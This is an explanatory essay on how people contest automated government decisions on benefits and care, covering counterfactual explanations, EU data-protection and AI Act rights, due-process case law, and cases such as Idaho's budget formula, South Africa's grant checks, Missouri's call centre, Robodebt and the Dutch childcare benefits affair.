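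People who wanted a bigger budget had to show that their "health and safety" required it, but no regulation defined the phrase. A program manager applied her own judgement, and the state did not give reasons when she refused. Judge Winmill ordered written standards. A service coordinator told him that most of her clients could not read the notice, and almost 39 per cent of participants had no legal guardian, so he told the state to find each person a competent helper before it confirmed a cut.

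By then the plaintiffs' lawyers had done about $400,000 worth of work over four years, which the state had to pay for. Few people could afford that much legal work to contest one budget. The case partly benefited the public too, because the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) opened the budget data to inspection and copying. But knowing what was wrong was not enough to fix it. According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the state still had no fair system years after a 2016 settlement, and in 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up work on a replacement.

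### Explanation, recourse and contestation

An explanation gives the reasons for a decision. Recourse is what a person can change to get a better result next time, and contestation is an argument that this result was wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) points out that recourse and contestation start from opposite assumptions. Someone who seeks recourse after being refused a loan accepts that they were a bad risk and wants to become a better one, while someone who contests the refusal maintains that they would have repaid.

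Computer scientists often offer a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change in the facts that would have changed the result. Suppose Mrs Novak's answers total 19 points, and level 4 starts at 20. The correct answer about the bath would have given her two more. Mrs Horak, another invented applicant, also has 19 points, but her form has no mistakes. The agency writes to both women, "With one more point you would have qualified for level 4." This is true for both, so Mrs Novak can't tell from it that her own total should have been 21.

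The agency could send her many other true sentences, and some would help her much more:

| Sentence in Mrs Novak's letter | Use for a later assessment | What it reveals now |
|---|---|---|
| With one more point you would have qualified. | She can ask again if her health gets worse | No error |
| If you had needed help to dress, you would have qualified. | She can ask again if dressing becomes difficult | No error, because she can dress herself |
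| If you had fallen twice in the past 28 days, you would have qualified. | She can ask again soon after a fall | The time limit in the rule |
| If you had needed help to bathe, you would have qualified. | None, because she already needs it | The mistake about the bath |
| We recorded that you bathe without help. | None | The mistake about the bath |

Recourse is more useful to a loan applicant, who usually benefits from paying off a debt anyway, than to Mrs Novak, who can get more hours only by becoming frailer or by claiming that she has.

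### Where the 2026 papers disagree

Freiesleben and his co-authors think that a counterfactual is too weak to overturn a decision, even when it looks suspicious. Suppose Mrs Novak learns that a neighbour with almost identical needs scored 20 and got level 4. If people with such similar needs ought to get the same help, one of the two levels is wrong, but it may be the neighbour's. The difference may also be justified, as when a bank lends to an 18-year-old but not to a 17-year-old.

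Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard. Information is good enough if it shows a possibility of error serious enough that somebody should review the decision. Some counterfactuals easily meet this standard. For example, a rejected job applicant who learns he would have got an interview if he were white has a strong case for a review.

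They disagree partly because they ask different questions. Freiesleben and colleagues set discrimination aside and ask whether a decision was correct by the decision-maker's own standards. They mostly picture two parties who both want the right answer, whereas Huang and Grote expect an institution to have reasons to hide its mistakes. The choice of bar matters in practice because an agency that demands proof before reopening a case will turn away people who can't get proof until the case is open. In home care, it makes more sense to use the lower bar for starting a review and the higher one for changing the result.

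The two papers agree about simple mistakes in the data. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because of an error in its record of her debts. A counterfactual might or might not mention debt, so the bank would do better to show her the record and ask whether it is right.

Freiesleben and his co-authors count incorrect data as one of three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. Another is a relevant fact that the system never considered, such as Mrs Novak's falls in the spring. The third, which applies to systems that learn from data, is disagreement between models. Developers can often train many models that perform equally well overall but disagree about particular people. Suppose 100 such models assess a man for a benefit, and 70 refuse him while 30 accept him. 70 of them are wrong if he qualifies and 30 are wrong if he doesn't, so a model picked at random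 has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about him. That is a good reason for someone to review the decision, though it doesn't show that he qualifies.

Stewart (2026) goes further in *Beyond Explanation*, arguing that people should be able to test the system themselves. He collected 168 legal disputes over algorithms. Among those with a result, challengers who had obtained evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and those without it won 1 of 11. Better explanations made no visible difference. Challengers lost all four cases in which the institution gave a detailed explanation but no access to evidence.

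These figures are weaker than they look. Stewart warns that challengers with strong cases may be more likely both to obtain evidence and to win, and he did all the coding himself. His method is also partly circular, because in borderline cases he counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, and people who can do that are likely to do better in court anyway. The figures fit what happened in Arkansas and Idaho, but they can't show how many more people would win if everyone had access.

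He proposes that anyone who receives an adverse decision should get up to 50 chances to change the inputs and see the result. Huang and Grote also favour letting the person ask repeated questions of their own choosing, but they would add a caseworker, because many people won't know what to ask. Mrs Novak, for example, might use all 50 chances without asking about the bath.

### Legal duties to give reasons

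In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the American legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that automated systems should keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that agencies could give people proper notice. She also wanted hearing officers to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's result. Bunnell recounts in *Remedying Public-Sector Algorithmic Harms* that one of her examples was Colorado's benefits system, which contained more than 900 mistakes and produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions.

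The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the main source of such rights in the European Union, and it also gives people a right to human intervention in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice explained what reasons the GDPR requires in Dun & Bradstreet Austria, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

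The Court added that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, so a company might comply by sending something like Mrs Novak's sentence about one more point. The GDPR separately lets people see the data held about them, and someone who wants to contest a decision should ask for both. Freiesleben and his co-authors argue that the regulation can also support a right to test the system with different inputs, but they present this as an interpretation, and the Court has not adopted it.

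Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies to decisions that significantly affect someone, in most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including public benefits. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, it doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, so it could help someone even if an official approved the system's score.

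Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 was to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that define high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. Article 86 depends on those definitions, so postponing them would leave its practical start date open to dispute. Article 86 also covers only AI systems, and the Act's definition of these excludes software that only applies rules written by people, so a points table like Mrs Novak's would probably not be covered.

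### Trade secrets, gaming and privacy

A company that has spent years developing a system has a fair reason to keep competitors from copying it. That reason was weak for Idaho's formula, which the state had built for its own use and did not need to sell. It was stronger for the test booklet Idaho's assessors used, which belonged to a publisher. The state let people look at the booklet but not copy it or use it at a hearing, even though a few points on the test could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Winmill thought the publisher's interest deserved protection but ruled that people must be able to use the relevant pages to challenge a cut. A court order could keep those pages from spreading.

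Idaho considered another company's test, whose publisher barred Medicaid recipients from seeing the manual. The ACLU of Idaho reports that a judge ruled that withholding the manual even during appeals "defies logic". The EU Court of Justice took a similar approach in Dun & Bradstreet, ruling that a company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. That protects the company, but it helps the customer only if the regulator or judge has time to examine the system.

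Idaho's publisher also feared that people would learn which answers brought more money. Someone could exaggerate on a home-care form, and Huang and Grote warn that well-connected people are best placed to exploit such knowledge. But an assessor can check answers by watching the person stand up or asking to see medical records. Telling Mrs Novak, after the decision, what the agency recorded about her also reveals much less than publishing every weight beforehand.

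The risk is greater for detectors. If a company explained exactly why its scanner had missed an altered abuse image, offenders could alter others in the same way. For fraud detection, Stewart would let only licensed representatives test the system. His limit of 50 queries is meant to stop anyone from mapping a system, but it also limits honest users. Checking every combination of five personal characteristics, with one alternative for each, takes 31 queries, but checking six takes 63, which is over the limit.

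Privacy can also justify withholding information. Repeated queries to a model may reveal something about the people whose records trained it, and comparing a person with similar applicants may identify those applicants. In child protection, a letter listing every record behind a score might reveal to violent parents which relative had reported them. An agency could remove the relative's name and still tell the parents what they are supposed to have done and when. If those details would also identify the relative, the agency could show the record to the parents' lawyer or a judge, but neither would know first-hand whether it is true.

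## Appeal: how a single decision is reopened

Suppose Mrs Novak's letter has shown her the mistake about the bath. She can ask someone other than the assessor to review the decision. Whether this gets her any more hours depends on the procedural rules.

### The working parts of an appeal

Mrs Novak first needs standing, the right to bring the appeal. She has it because the decision is about her. Her daughter may need a signed authority to act for her, and a neighbour who notices that Mrs Novak has stopped washing usually has no standing. In Australian home care, about one in six of the review requests finalised by June 2026 failed for lack of standing.

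In American food assistance, a household has 90 days to ask for a hearing, but it keeps its benefits while it waits only if it asks before the cut takes effect, usually within about ten days of the notice. If it keeps its benefits and then loses the appeal, it has to pay them back. A household that receives $200 a month and waits three months for a decision risks owing $600, which may deter a family with a good case.

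Only people who already get help can keep it during an appeal. Mrs Novak would keep her six hours, but an applicant whom the agency had refused outright would get nothing. An adult whom the software has mistaken for a teenager also stays restricted while she waits.

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. The reviewer may have only Mrs Novak's word against a tick on a form. If she has to prove that she can't bathe alone, she loses, but if the agency has to prove that she can, she wins. Agencies usually put the burden on applicants. The case for shifting it to the agency is stronger when the agency is cutting help it has already approved, because it should be able to say what has changed.

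The rules on evidence can matter even more. A reviewer limited to the original file will see that the form is marked "bathes without help" and that the program scored that answer correctly. A note from her doctor would expose the mistake, if the reviewer is allowed to read it.

A reviewer who can replace the agency's decision can put Mrs Novak on level 4 that day. Other reviewers, usually including courts, can only set the decision aside and send the case back to the agency, which may run the same program on the same answers. Even if she wins completely, the 28-day rule may still apply to the next applicant.

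### Goldberg, Mathews and the cost of a hearing

In the late 1960s New York City stopped Juan DeJesus's welfare payments because he had refused counselling and rehabilitation for drug addiction, though he said he didn't use drugs. The city gave people in his position seven days' notice and let them object in writing, but it held a full hearing only after the payments had stopped. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to three that the hearing had to come first.

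Justice William Brennan reasoned that an eligible person who loses welfare may have nothing to live on while he waits, and that looking for food every day makes it harder to fight the decision. Written objections weren't enough, because many recipients couldn't write well or pay someone to write for them. The city therefore had to give its reasons and let recipients speak in person, present evidence, question witnesses against them and bring a lawyer if they could find one. An official who had not made the original decision had to decide the case based on the evidence from the hearing and explain the result.

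Justice Hugo Black dissented. He predicted that if the government found it hard to stop payments, it would investigate applicants more thoroughly before starting them, and those in need would wait longer.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court declined to require a prior hearing for disability benefits and set out a general test. Judges must consider how much the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to make a mistake and how much an extra safeguard would help, and what the safeguard would cost the government. Written as a sum, the test favours a safeguard when:

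cost of the safeguard < number of errors it prevents × harm of each error

Suppose an agency cuts the care of 10,000 people a year, and a phone call before each cut would cost $40, or $400,000 in all. If the calls reduced wrong cuts from 8 per cent to 5 per cent, they would prevent 300 errors, at about $1,333 each. The calls would be worth making if each error did more harm than that. A woman who wrongly loses four hours of care a week for three months loses 52 hours, which would cost $3,120 to buy at $60 an hour, so on these figures the agency should make the calls.

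The justices thought a wrong decision would harm George Eldridge less than the welfare recipients in Goldberg, and that a hearing would do less to prevent one. Disability benefits didn't depend on poverty, so a worker who lost them might have other income or could apply for welfare. Disability decisions also rested mainly on doctors' reports, so a hearing in person seemed unlikely to make the decisions much more accurate.

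In 1976 the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw criticised the test for leaving out values such as dignity and equality. Someone who loses her case may still have reason to care whether anyone listened to her, but a hearing that doesn't change the result prevents no error, so the test gives it no weight. The test also counts a dollar lost by a hungry family the same as a dollar saved by the government, unless a judge adjusts the measure of harm. And it requires an estimate of how often the agency is wrong, which is hard to get from appeals.

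### How few errors an appeal reaches

In Eldridge's case, the two sides gave the justices very different reversal rates. Reviewers had reversed 58.6 per cent of the decisions that people appealed after an internal reconsideration, but the overall reversal rate was 3.3 per cent. The higher figure, like the Australian review figures, covered only people who had chosen to appeal, while the lower one was calculated as if every unappealed decision were correct. The justices found neither figure very helpful, partly because claimants could add new evidence during the process, so a reversal didn't always mean that the first official had made a mistake.

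Some invented figures show how much an appeal system can miss. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. If 3 per cent of the 5,000 people affected appeal, and 60 per cent of those win, reviewers correct 90 errors and leave 4,910 in place. Raising the appeal rate helps, but slowly:

| Share of the 5,000 who appeal | Appeals | Errors corrected | Errors that stand |
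|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 30 | 4,970 |
| 3% | 150 | 90 | 4,910 |
| 10% | 500 | 300 | 4,700 |
| 30% | 1,500 | 900 | 4,100 |
| 100% | 5,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |

If the agency instead cut the error rate of its first decisions from 5 to 4 per cent, 1,000 fewer people would receive a wrong decision. That is more than the number of errors reviewers would correct if 30 per cent of the people affected appealed. The table also overstates how many errors appeals correct, because some of the 5,000 errors will have given people too much help, and hardly anyone appeals against that.

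Appeal rates vary widely. According to the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, by 2019 claimants had appealed about 10 per cent of some 4 million decisions on Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. Tribunals had overturned about 5 per cent of the 4 million. The appeal rate among dissatisfied claimants must have been higher than 10 per cent, since the total includes claimants who got what they wanted.

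The health research organisation KFF studied Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of US public health insurance for older people. In 2023, patients and doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of insurers' refusals to approve a treatment in advance, and insurers at least partly reversed 81.7 per cent of the appealed refusals. If even one in five of the unappealed refusals was also wrong, these errors would outnumber the corrected ones by nearly two to one.

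For their book *The Appeal of Internal Review* (2003), Dave Cowan and Simon Halliday asked homeless people in England why they had not challenged a council's refusal to house them. Some didn't know they could. Others expected the council to side with itself, thought the rules left no room for argument, or were worn out. A clearer refusal letter would help people who didn't know they could challenge the decision, but probably not those who were worn out.

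Mashaw concluded from American disability insurance that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's mistakes. In *Due Process on Hold*, Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026) use his argument to support continuous monitoring of a benefits system's performance, rather than waiting for complaints.

### South Africa: an appeal that repeated the check

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people the pandemic had left without enough to live on. It now pays R370 a month (about $23) to roughly 8 million people. Software checks applicants' bank accounts against an income limit of R624 a month and searches government records, such as tax and unemployment insurance files, for signs of other support. It counts every deposit as income, even a temporary loan or someone else's money (Wits University, *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social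 grant*, 2026).

Rejected applicants could appeal online, but the appeal repeated the same flawed checks, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). The regulations also barred new evidence, so a man the software had rejected over an old unemployment insurance record could not submit proof that the record was out of date.

In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), decided in January, the High Court in Pretoria struck down both the automated vetting and the limits on appeals. Judge Leonard Twala found that the government kept using databases it knew to be inaccurate, and called it "absurd" to expect applicants to keep the state's records up to date. He deleted the word "not" from the regulation so that applicants could present new evidence on appeal. The government had already conceded that its appeal process was too narrow, and Twala thought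 it should become a complete rehearing.

Twala also concluded that the checks served to save money by keeping eligible people out. Approvals had fallen from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new rules took effect. The checks can't explain all of that drop, because the same rules cut the income limit from R595 to R350. Still, the government estimated that more than 18 million people qualified, but it budgeted for far fewer.

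The organisations that brought the case argue that the databases wrongly exclude 33 per cent of applicants and that reviewers reject 99 per cent of appeals (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). That rejection rate is alarming only if there is good evidence that the first decisions were often wrong, since reviewers should reject nearly every appeal if those decisions were nearly always right. The court had a 2021 estimate that 35 per cent of eligible claimants were falsely rejected, which researchers had inferred from the age of the unemployment data and how often people change jobs. The estimate is rough, but even if the true figure were 5 per cent, an appeal that almost nobody wins and that admits no new evidence would be a poor way to find the mistakes.

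The government appealed. At the hearing in August 2026, its lawyers defended the checks as protection against fraud and waste. About 15 million people were on the system, and one lawyer warned that having staff process them would cause "administrative paralysis" (Damons, 2026, in *South Africa*). The lawyer accepted that outdated records could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have the information corrected. This is hard to reconcile with the government's concession in the High Court that new evidence was barred.

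The Treasury estimated that the High Court's order would cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year. That estimate depends on how far the government would have to raise the grant and the income limit, so it is not a reason to refuse bank statements on appeal.

The Supreme Court of Appeal had not given judgment by 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). South African law normally suspends an order while a higher court considers it, so applicants have benefited little from their win. The government has extended the grant until March 2028.

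### Missouri: a hearing that nobody could reach

Missouri requires an interview before it grants food assistance, and most applicants do the interview by telephone. Mary Holmes applied in January 2022 and called at least eleven times over the following month, sometimes holding for more than two hours, without reaching anyone who could interview her. The state then rejected her application because she had not been interviewed. It approved her in March 2023, after she sued.

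Software made both the waiting and the refusals worse. *Holmes et al v. Knodell*, a May 2024 ruling by the US District Court for the Western District of Missouri, describes how the phone system estimated a caller's wait, added two hours and ended the call if the total ran past closing time. The lines closed at six, so a caller at two o'clock facing a wait of just over two hours would have been cut off. In July 2023 the system turned away 64,053 calls to the interview line. Another program rejected every application that had no interview after 30 days, no matter how often the applicant had tried to get one. The state rejected almost 60,000 applications for this reason in 2023.

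An ordinary appeal doesn't deal with this well. A reviewer who looked only at Holmes's file would see that she hadn't had the interview the rules required, and might find the refusal correct.

The District Court ruled that refusing people in this way violated due process. A year later it ordered the state to answer 90 per cent of callers within 20 minutes and to reject no more than 20 per cent of applications because of a missed interview. The state appealed, arguing that a hearing after the refusal was enough protection.

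In August 2026 a federal appeals court rejected that argument in *Holmes v. Bax*, the same case renamed for a new state director. Judge Bobby Shepherd applied the Mathews test. He reasoned that food was a vital interest, that a later hearing could not make up for going without it, and that giving applicants real access to an interview was a comparatively modest burden. He relied on Goldberg for the point about later hearings, although Goldberg concerned people who were losing welfare they already had, and Holmes was an applicant.

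Shepherd nevertheless cancelled the order to fix the call centre. The District Court hadn't considered whether the plaintiffs had another adequate legal remedy, and its order covered every applicant in Missouri, not just the people who had sued. He also removed the advocacy group Empower Missouri from the case for lack of standing. The District Court must now decide what relief, if any, the individual plaintiffs should get. In September 2025, 37 per cent of the state's refusals were still solely for a missed interview, according to NCLEJ's *SNAP Advocates Defend Victories in Lawsuit Over Missouri SNAP Dysfunction* (2025), a statement from the plaintiffs' lawyers.

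### The call centre as a queue

Mary Holmes went without food in Missouri, although nobody had written a rule that she should. Daw and colleagues call this "emergent arbitrariness", because whether an applicant gets help depends on whether a call happens to get through. They modelled the call centre as a queue to find out what would fix it.

In the model, new applicants call at a steady rate and a fixed number of staff answer. Callers who give up while waiting may call back within hours, call back days later, or never call again. Those who get through may still have to call back with documents. Approved applicants either return months later to renew their benefits or leave the program.

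When the centre is overloaded, the model has a simple consequence. Once the number of households on the program is steady, new ones can join only as fast as old ones leave, so:

applicants who give up for good = new applicants − successful interviews that go to new applicants

Suppose 100 new people call each day and staff complete 120 successful interviews, half of them renewals. Sixty of the new callers succeed and 40 eventually give up. Doubling the time between renewals could reduce renewals to a third of the interviews, so 80 new callers would succeed and 20 would go without help. Redialling may improve one caller's chances, but it doesn't create more interviews and it makes the queue longer for everyone.

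The researchers fitted the model to court records from four of the state's call centres. At one of them, 52 staff faced about 2,930 calls a day, and the model attributes only about 620 of those calls to new applicants. The standard staffing formula, Erlang-A, assumes that people who hang up never call back. The centre would need 125 staff to bring its average wait below a minute according to that formula, and 194 according to the new model. The gap varies a lot between centres, and at one both methods gave 58.

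The state could also reduce waits by shortening calls. It had estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff to bring waits below two minutes. Based on the model, 50 more might be enough if staff also halved the average length of a call, and none might be needed if they cut it by three-quarters. A three-quarters cut looks unrealistic for an interview that has to establish a family's income, and even halving calls could lead to more wrong decisions if staff rushed.

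These numbers are better for comparing options than for predicting waits. The records don't show who redialled, so the researchers tried a range of plausible assumptions. At the centre with 52 staff, answered callers had actually waited about two hours, and the model's estimates were off by 27 minutes on average. The model also can't show whether a particular applicant would get through within 30 days, which is what matters to her.

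### Article 22: a right to a human decision

Applicants in Missouri wanted to speak to a person and couldn't reach one. In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

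Under Article 22's contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. But the article doesn't require the reviewer to be independent, assign the burden of proof or set out what happens to the person while she waits. A public care agency would normally rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law, and that law sets the details of the safeguards. Mrs Novak's rights would therefore depend largely on her own country's statute.

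Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so companies and agencies can avoid it by having a person make the decision. European data protection authorities have advised that human review counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their part in most of the decisions little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what the reviewers were qualified to judge, and the reviewers had not spoken to the drivers.

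The EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 of the GDPR to some scores in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise she would have had no remedy against SCHUFA, and the bank could have told her little because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

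On that reading, Article 22 could cover a child-risk score that caseworkers almost always follow, even though a caseworker signs each decision. It probably would not cover a score that they often overrule, as screeners in Allegheny County did. To tell whether Article 22 applied, an agency would need records of how often its staff overrule the score.

Regulators have started to impose fines. In November 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €5 million, partly because couriers managed and scored by its software had no proper way to get a human to intervene or to contest a decision. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 after its software refused credit cards to customers with good credit and the company did not properly explain why when they asked.

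In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

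## From repeated errors to a changed rule: courts, ombudsmen and inquiries

From 2016 onwards, members of an Australian tribunal rejected the same welfare calculation in 431 cases, but the department responsible kept using it. In the Netherlands, parents who had made small paperwork mistakes kept losing in court until the highest administrative judges changed their minds in October 2019. Both governments were trying to recover money, not to protect the people they pursued, but the money came from benefits meant to support those people. In both countries, the rule stayed in place despite producing thousands of individual errors.

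### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on people's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office held only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole year. Comparing those totals with the income people had declared produced 866,857 possible overpayments for the first three tax years covered, according to the passages reprinted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The department asked recipients to explain the difference online. If they didn't, it spread the employer's total evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as their fortnightly income.

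Tom, an invented student, has no job from July to December and receives $500 a fortnight in benefits. From January to June he earns $2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. He declares everything correctly. His employer reports $26,000 and gives the whole tax year as the period of employment. Suppose that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight:

| Each fortnight | July to December | January to June |
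|---|---|---|
| Tom's real earnings | $0 | $2,000 |
| Benefit he received | $500 | $0 |
| Benefit due on his real earnings | $500 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due after averaging | $50 | $50 |

Averaging makes it look as if Tom received $450 too much in each of 13 fortnights, a total of $5,850. A 10 per cent penalty brings the bill to $6,435, although he owes nothing. He gets no credit for the $50 a fortnight he was supposedly due from January to June, because he didn't claim then.

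The calculation would have been correct if Tom had earned the same amount every fortnight. Before Robodebt, officials seldom used averaging, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the result was right. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging, pointed out in The Conversation that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. To disprove the debt, Tom might need payslips from five years earlier, which nobody had told him to keep.

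Officials had early warnings. In 2014 the Department of Human Services found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amounts its staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, a guide to the later Royal Commission's findings. This shows that averaging was a poor substitute for checking, though not how large the differences were. In a 2015 pilot about 60 per cent of recipients did not respond to the department, so it could expect to rely on averaging in most cases.

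A lawyer at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had also advised in 2014 that averaged debts might not comply with the law. The proposal that reached a Cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while the two departments were preparing the proposal.

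### Why hundreds of lost appeals changed nothing

A person with a Robodebt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could decide the case afresh. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who had sat on the tribunal for almost 40 years, ruled that averaging was an unlawful way to raise a debt. He made four similar rulings that year. The Canberra Times reports that the Royal Commission found 431 cases in which tribunal members were not satisfied with averaged debts and 114 in which they accepted averaging. In those 114 cases, the members had not considered the legal principles that might make averaging unlawful.

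Those 545 cases amount to about one for every 800 people affected. *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a Royal Commission, reports that the department raised debts against approximately 433,000 people. Giving up 431 debts at the average of roughly $4,000 each would have cost the department about $1.7 million, a small fraction of the scheme's promised savings. The Australian Greens' *Robodebt* puts those savings at $1.5 billion.

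The tribunal held its first-level hearings in private and did not publish the decisions. If the department had appealed, the case would have moved to a second level, where the ruling would have become public, but the department never did. Carney testified that it had usually "rapidly appealed" when a major policy was at stake (The New Daily, 2023). By accepting each loss, the department could keep the reasoning out of public view and apply averaging to the next person.

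Some officials did not know what the tribunal had decided. The manager of the department's appeals branch admitted she had not read a key ruling, according to another report in The New Daily (2023). She said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person, and a much smaller team could have kept up by reading only the decisions the department had lost.

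Bill Shorten, a minister in the Labor government that later replaced the Coalition, was not neutral about his opponents, but he described their choice accurately. In *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, he said they could have appealed or changed the policy, but instead they "just pretended the decisions weren't happening."

Carney's term on the tribunal ended in September 2017, and the government did not renew it. The Royal Commission found too little evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. Carney then published an article, which helped prompt Social Services to ask the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. The firm's draft of August 2018 concluded that averaging was not permissible. Nobody finalised the draft or acted on it, and the scheme ran for another 15 months.

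### How officials misled the Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation on his own initiative in early 2017, when newspapers were reporting many complaints about the scheme. He did not need to wait for the tribunal and could examine the whole system. He reported within months.

His staff met officials from both departments on 16 January. The Social Services officials did not disclose their department's 2014 legal advice. When the Ombudsman's office later received it, Social Services falsely said that the advice concerned a different proposal and that Human Services had since adjusted the process. In April the Ombudsman found that the scheme complied with the law. Ministers and officials now had an independent finding in their favour, much as Kenneth Donaldson's failed petitions had seemed to justify the hospital that held him.

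The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found that she and Withnell had engaged in corrupt conduct, and it cleared four other people the Royal Commission had referred to it. It referred neither official to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made to its investigators could not be used in a criminal trial. Its report came out nine years after the Ombudsman's.

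### What finally stopped Robodebt

In 2019 Victoria Legal Aid brought test cases in the Federal Court. The department reduced the debt of the first client, Madeleine Masterton, to zero, which left the judge little to decide. It also dropped its claim against Deanna Amato, but it had already taken her tax refund, so her lawyers could still argue about interest. The government's chief legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, had advised in September that aspects of averaging were unlawful. In November the government stopped relying on averaging alone, and later that month it conceded Amato's case. The court then declared her debt invalid.

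That declaration concerned one woman. The government later promised to cancel all debts based on averaging and repay what it had collected. It refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. In November 2020, it agreed to settle a class action for $112 million on the day the trial was due to start.

A new government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022 and gave it access to evidence that the class action's lawyers had not seen. The commission reported in July 2023, and the lawyers used this evidence to seek more compensation. On 23 June 2026 a judge approved a further settlement of $548.5 million, including $475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of $3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than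 $2.4 billion. The written-off debts and the two settlements add up to almost exactly that, so most of the cost may be money the government had no right to claim.

The payments were due before the end of 2026, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. A law that received royal assent on 18 September stops the government from counting the payments as income when it calculates benefits, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). Without it, some claimants might have lost part of their benefits because they were compensated for an earlier benefit error. Neither the payments nor the law can help the people who died by suicide while the department was pursuing them.

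### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and settle the final amount with the tax office afterwards. They must pay part of the childcare cost themselves. For years, if they could not prove they had paid their full share, the tax office could reclaim the whole year's benefit.

Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 and the benefit covers €10,000. She should pay the other €2,000 but can prove only €1,500 of it. Her records account for €11,500, or about 96 per cent of the cost. Under a proportional rule she would keep that share of the benefit and repay roughly €417, but under the all-or-nothing rule she had to repay the full €10,000. The tax office also refused ordinary payment plans to many parents it accused of intent or gross negligence, so a debt like this could ruin a family.

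From 2013 the tax office used a risk-scoring model to help choose which applications its staff would check. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this was discriminatory, and later fined the tax office €2.75 million over its handling of nationality data.

Although the model did not decide who had to repay, it made the harsh rule fall more heavily on some families, even if they made no more mistakes than others. Suppose 5 per cent of parents in every group have a gap in their records, and the tax office checks 10 per cent of Dutch parents and 30 per cent of foreign parents. Out of every 10,000 parents in each group, 50 Dutch parents and 150 foreign parents would lose a year's benefit. If the tax office looked only at the parents it had caught, it might conclude that foreigners were three times as likely to break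 the rules.

Parents could take their cases to independent judges, but the highest administrative court, a division of the Council of State, held that the law required full repayment. Lower courts largely followed it. On 23 October 2019 the division reversed its position and ruled that the tax office could take proportionality into account, although Parliament had not changed the law in the meantime. In a 2021 review of its own conduct, the division acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

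Robodebt's victims often won their appeals, but their wins did little to change the scheme. Dutch parents lost theirs, and each loss made the rule they were challenging look more secure. An official who counted the appeals the government lost would have noticed a problem in Australia but might have found the Dutch figures reassuring.

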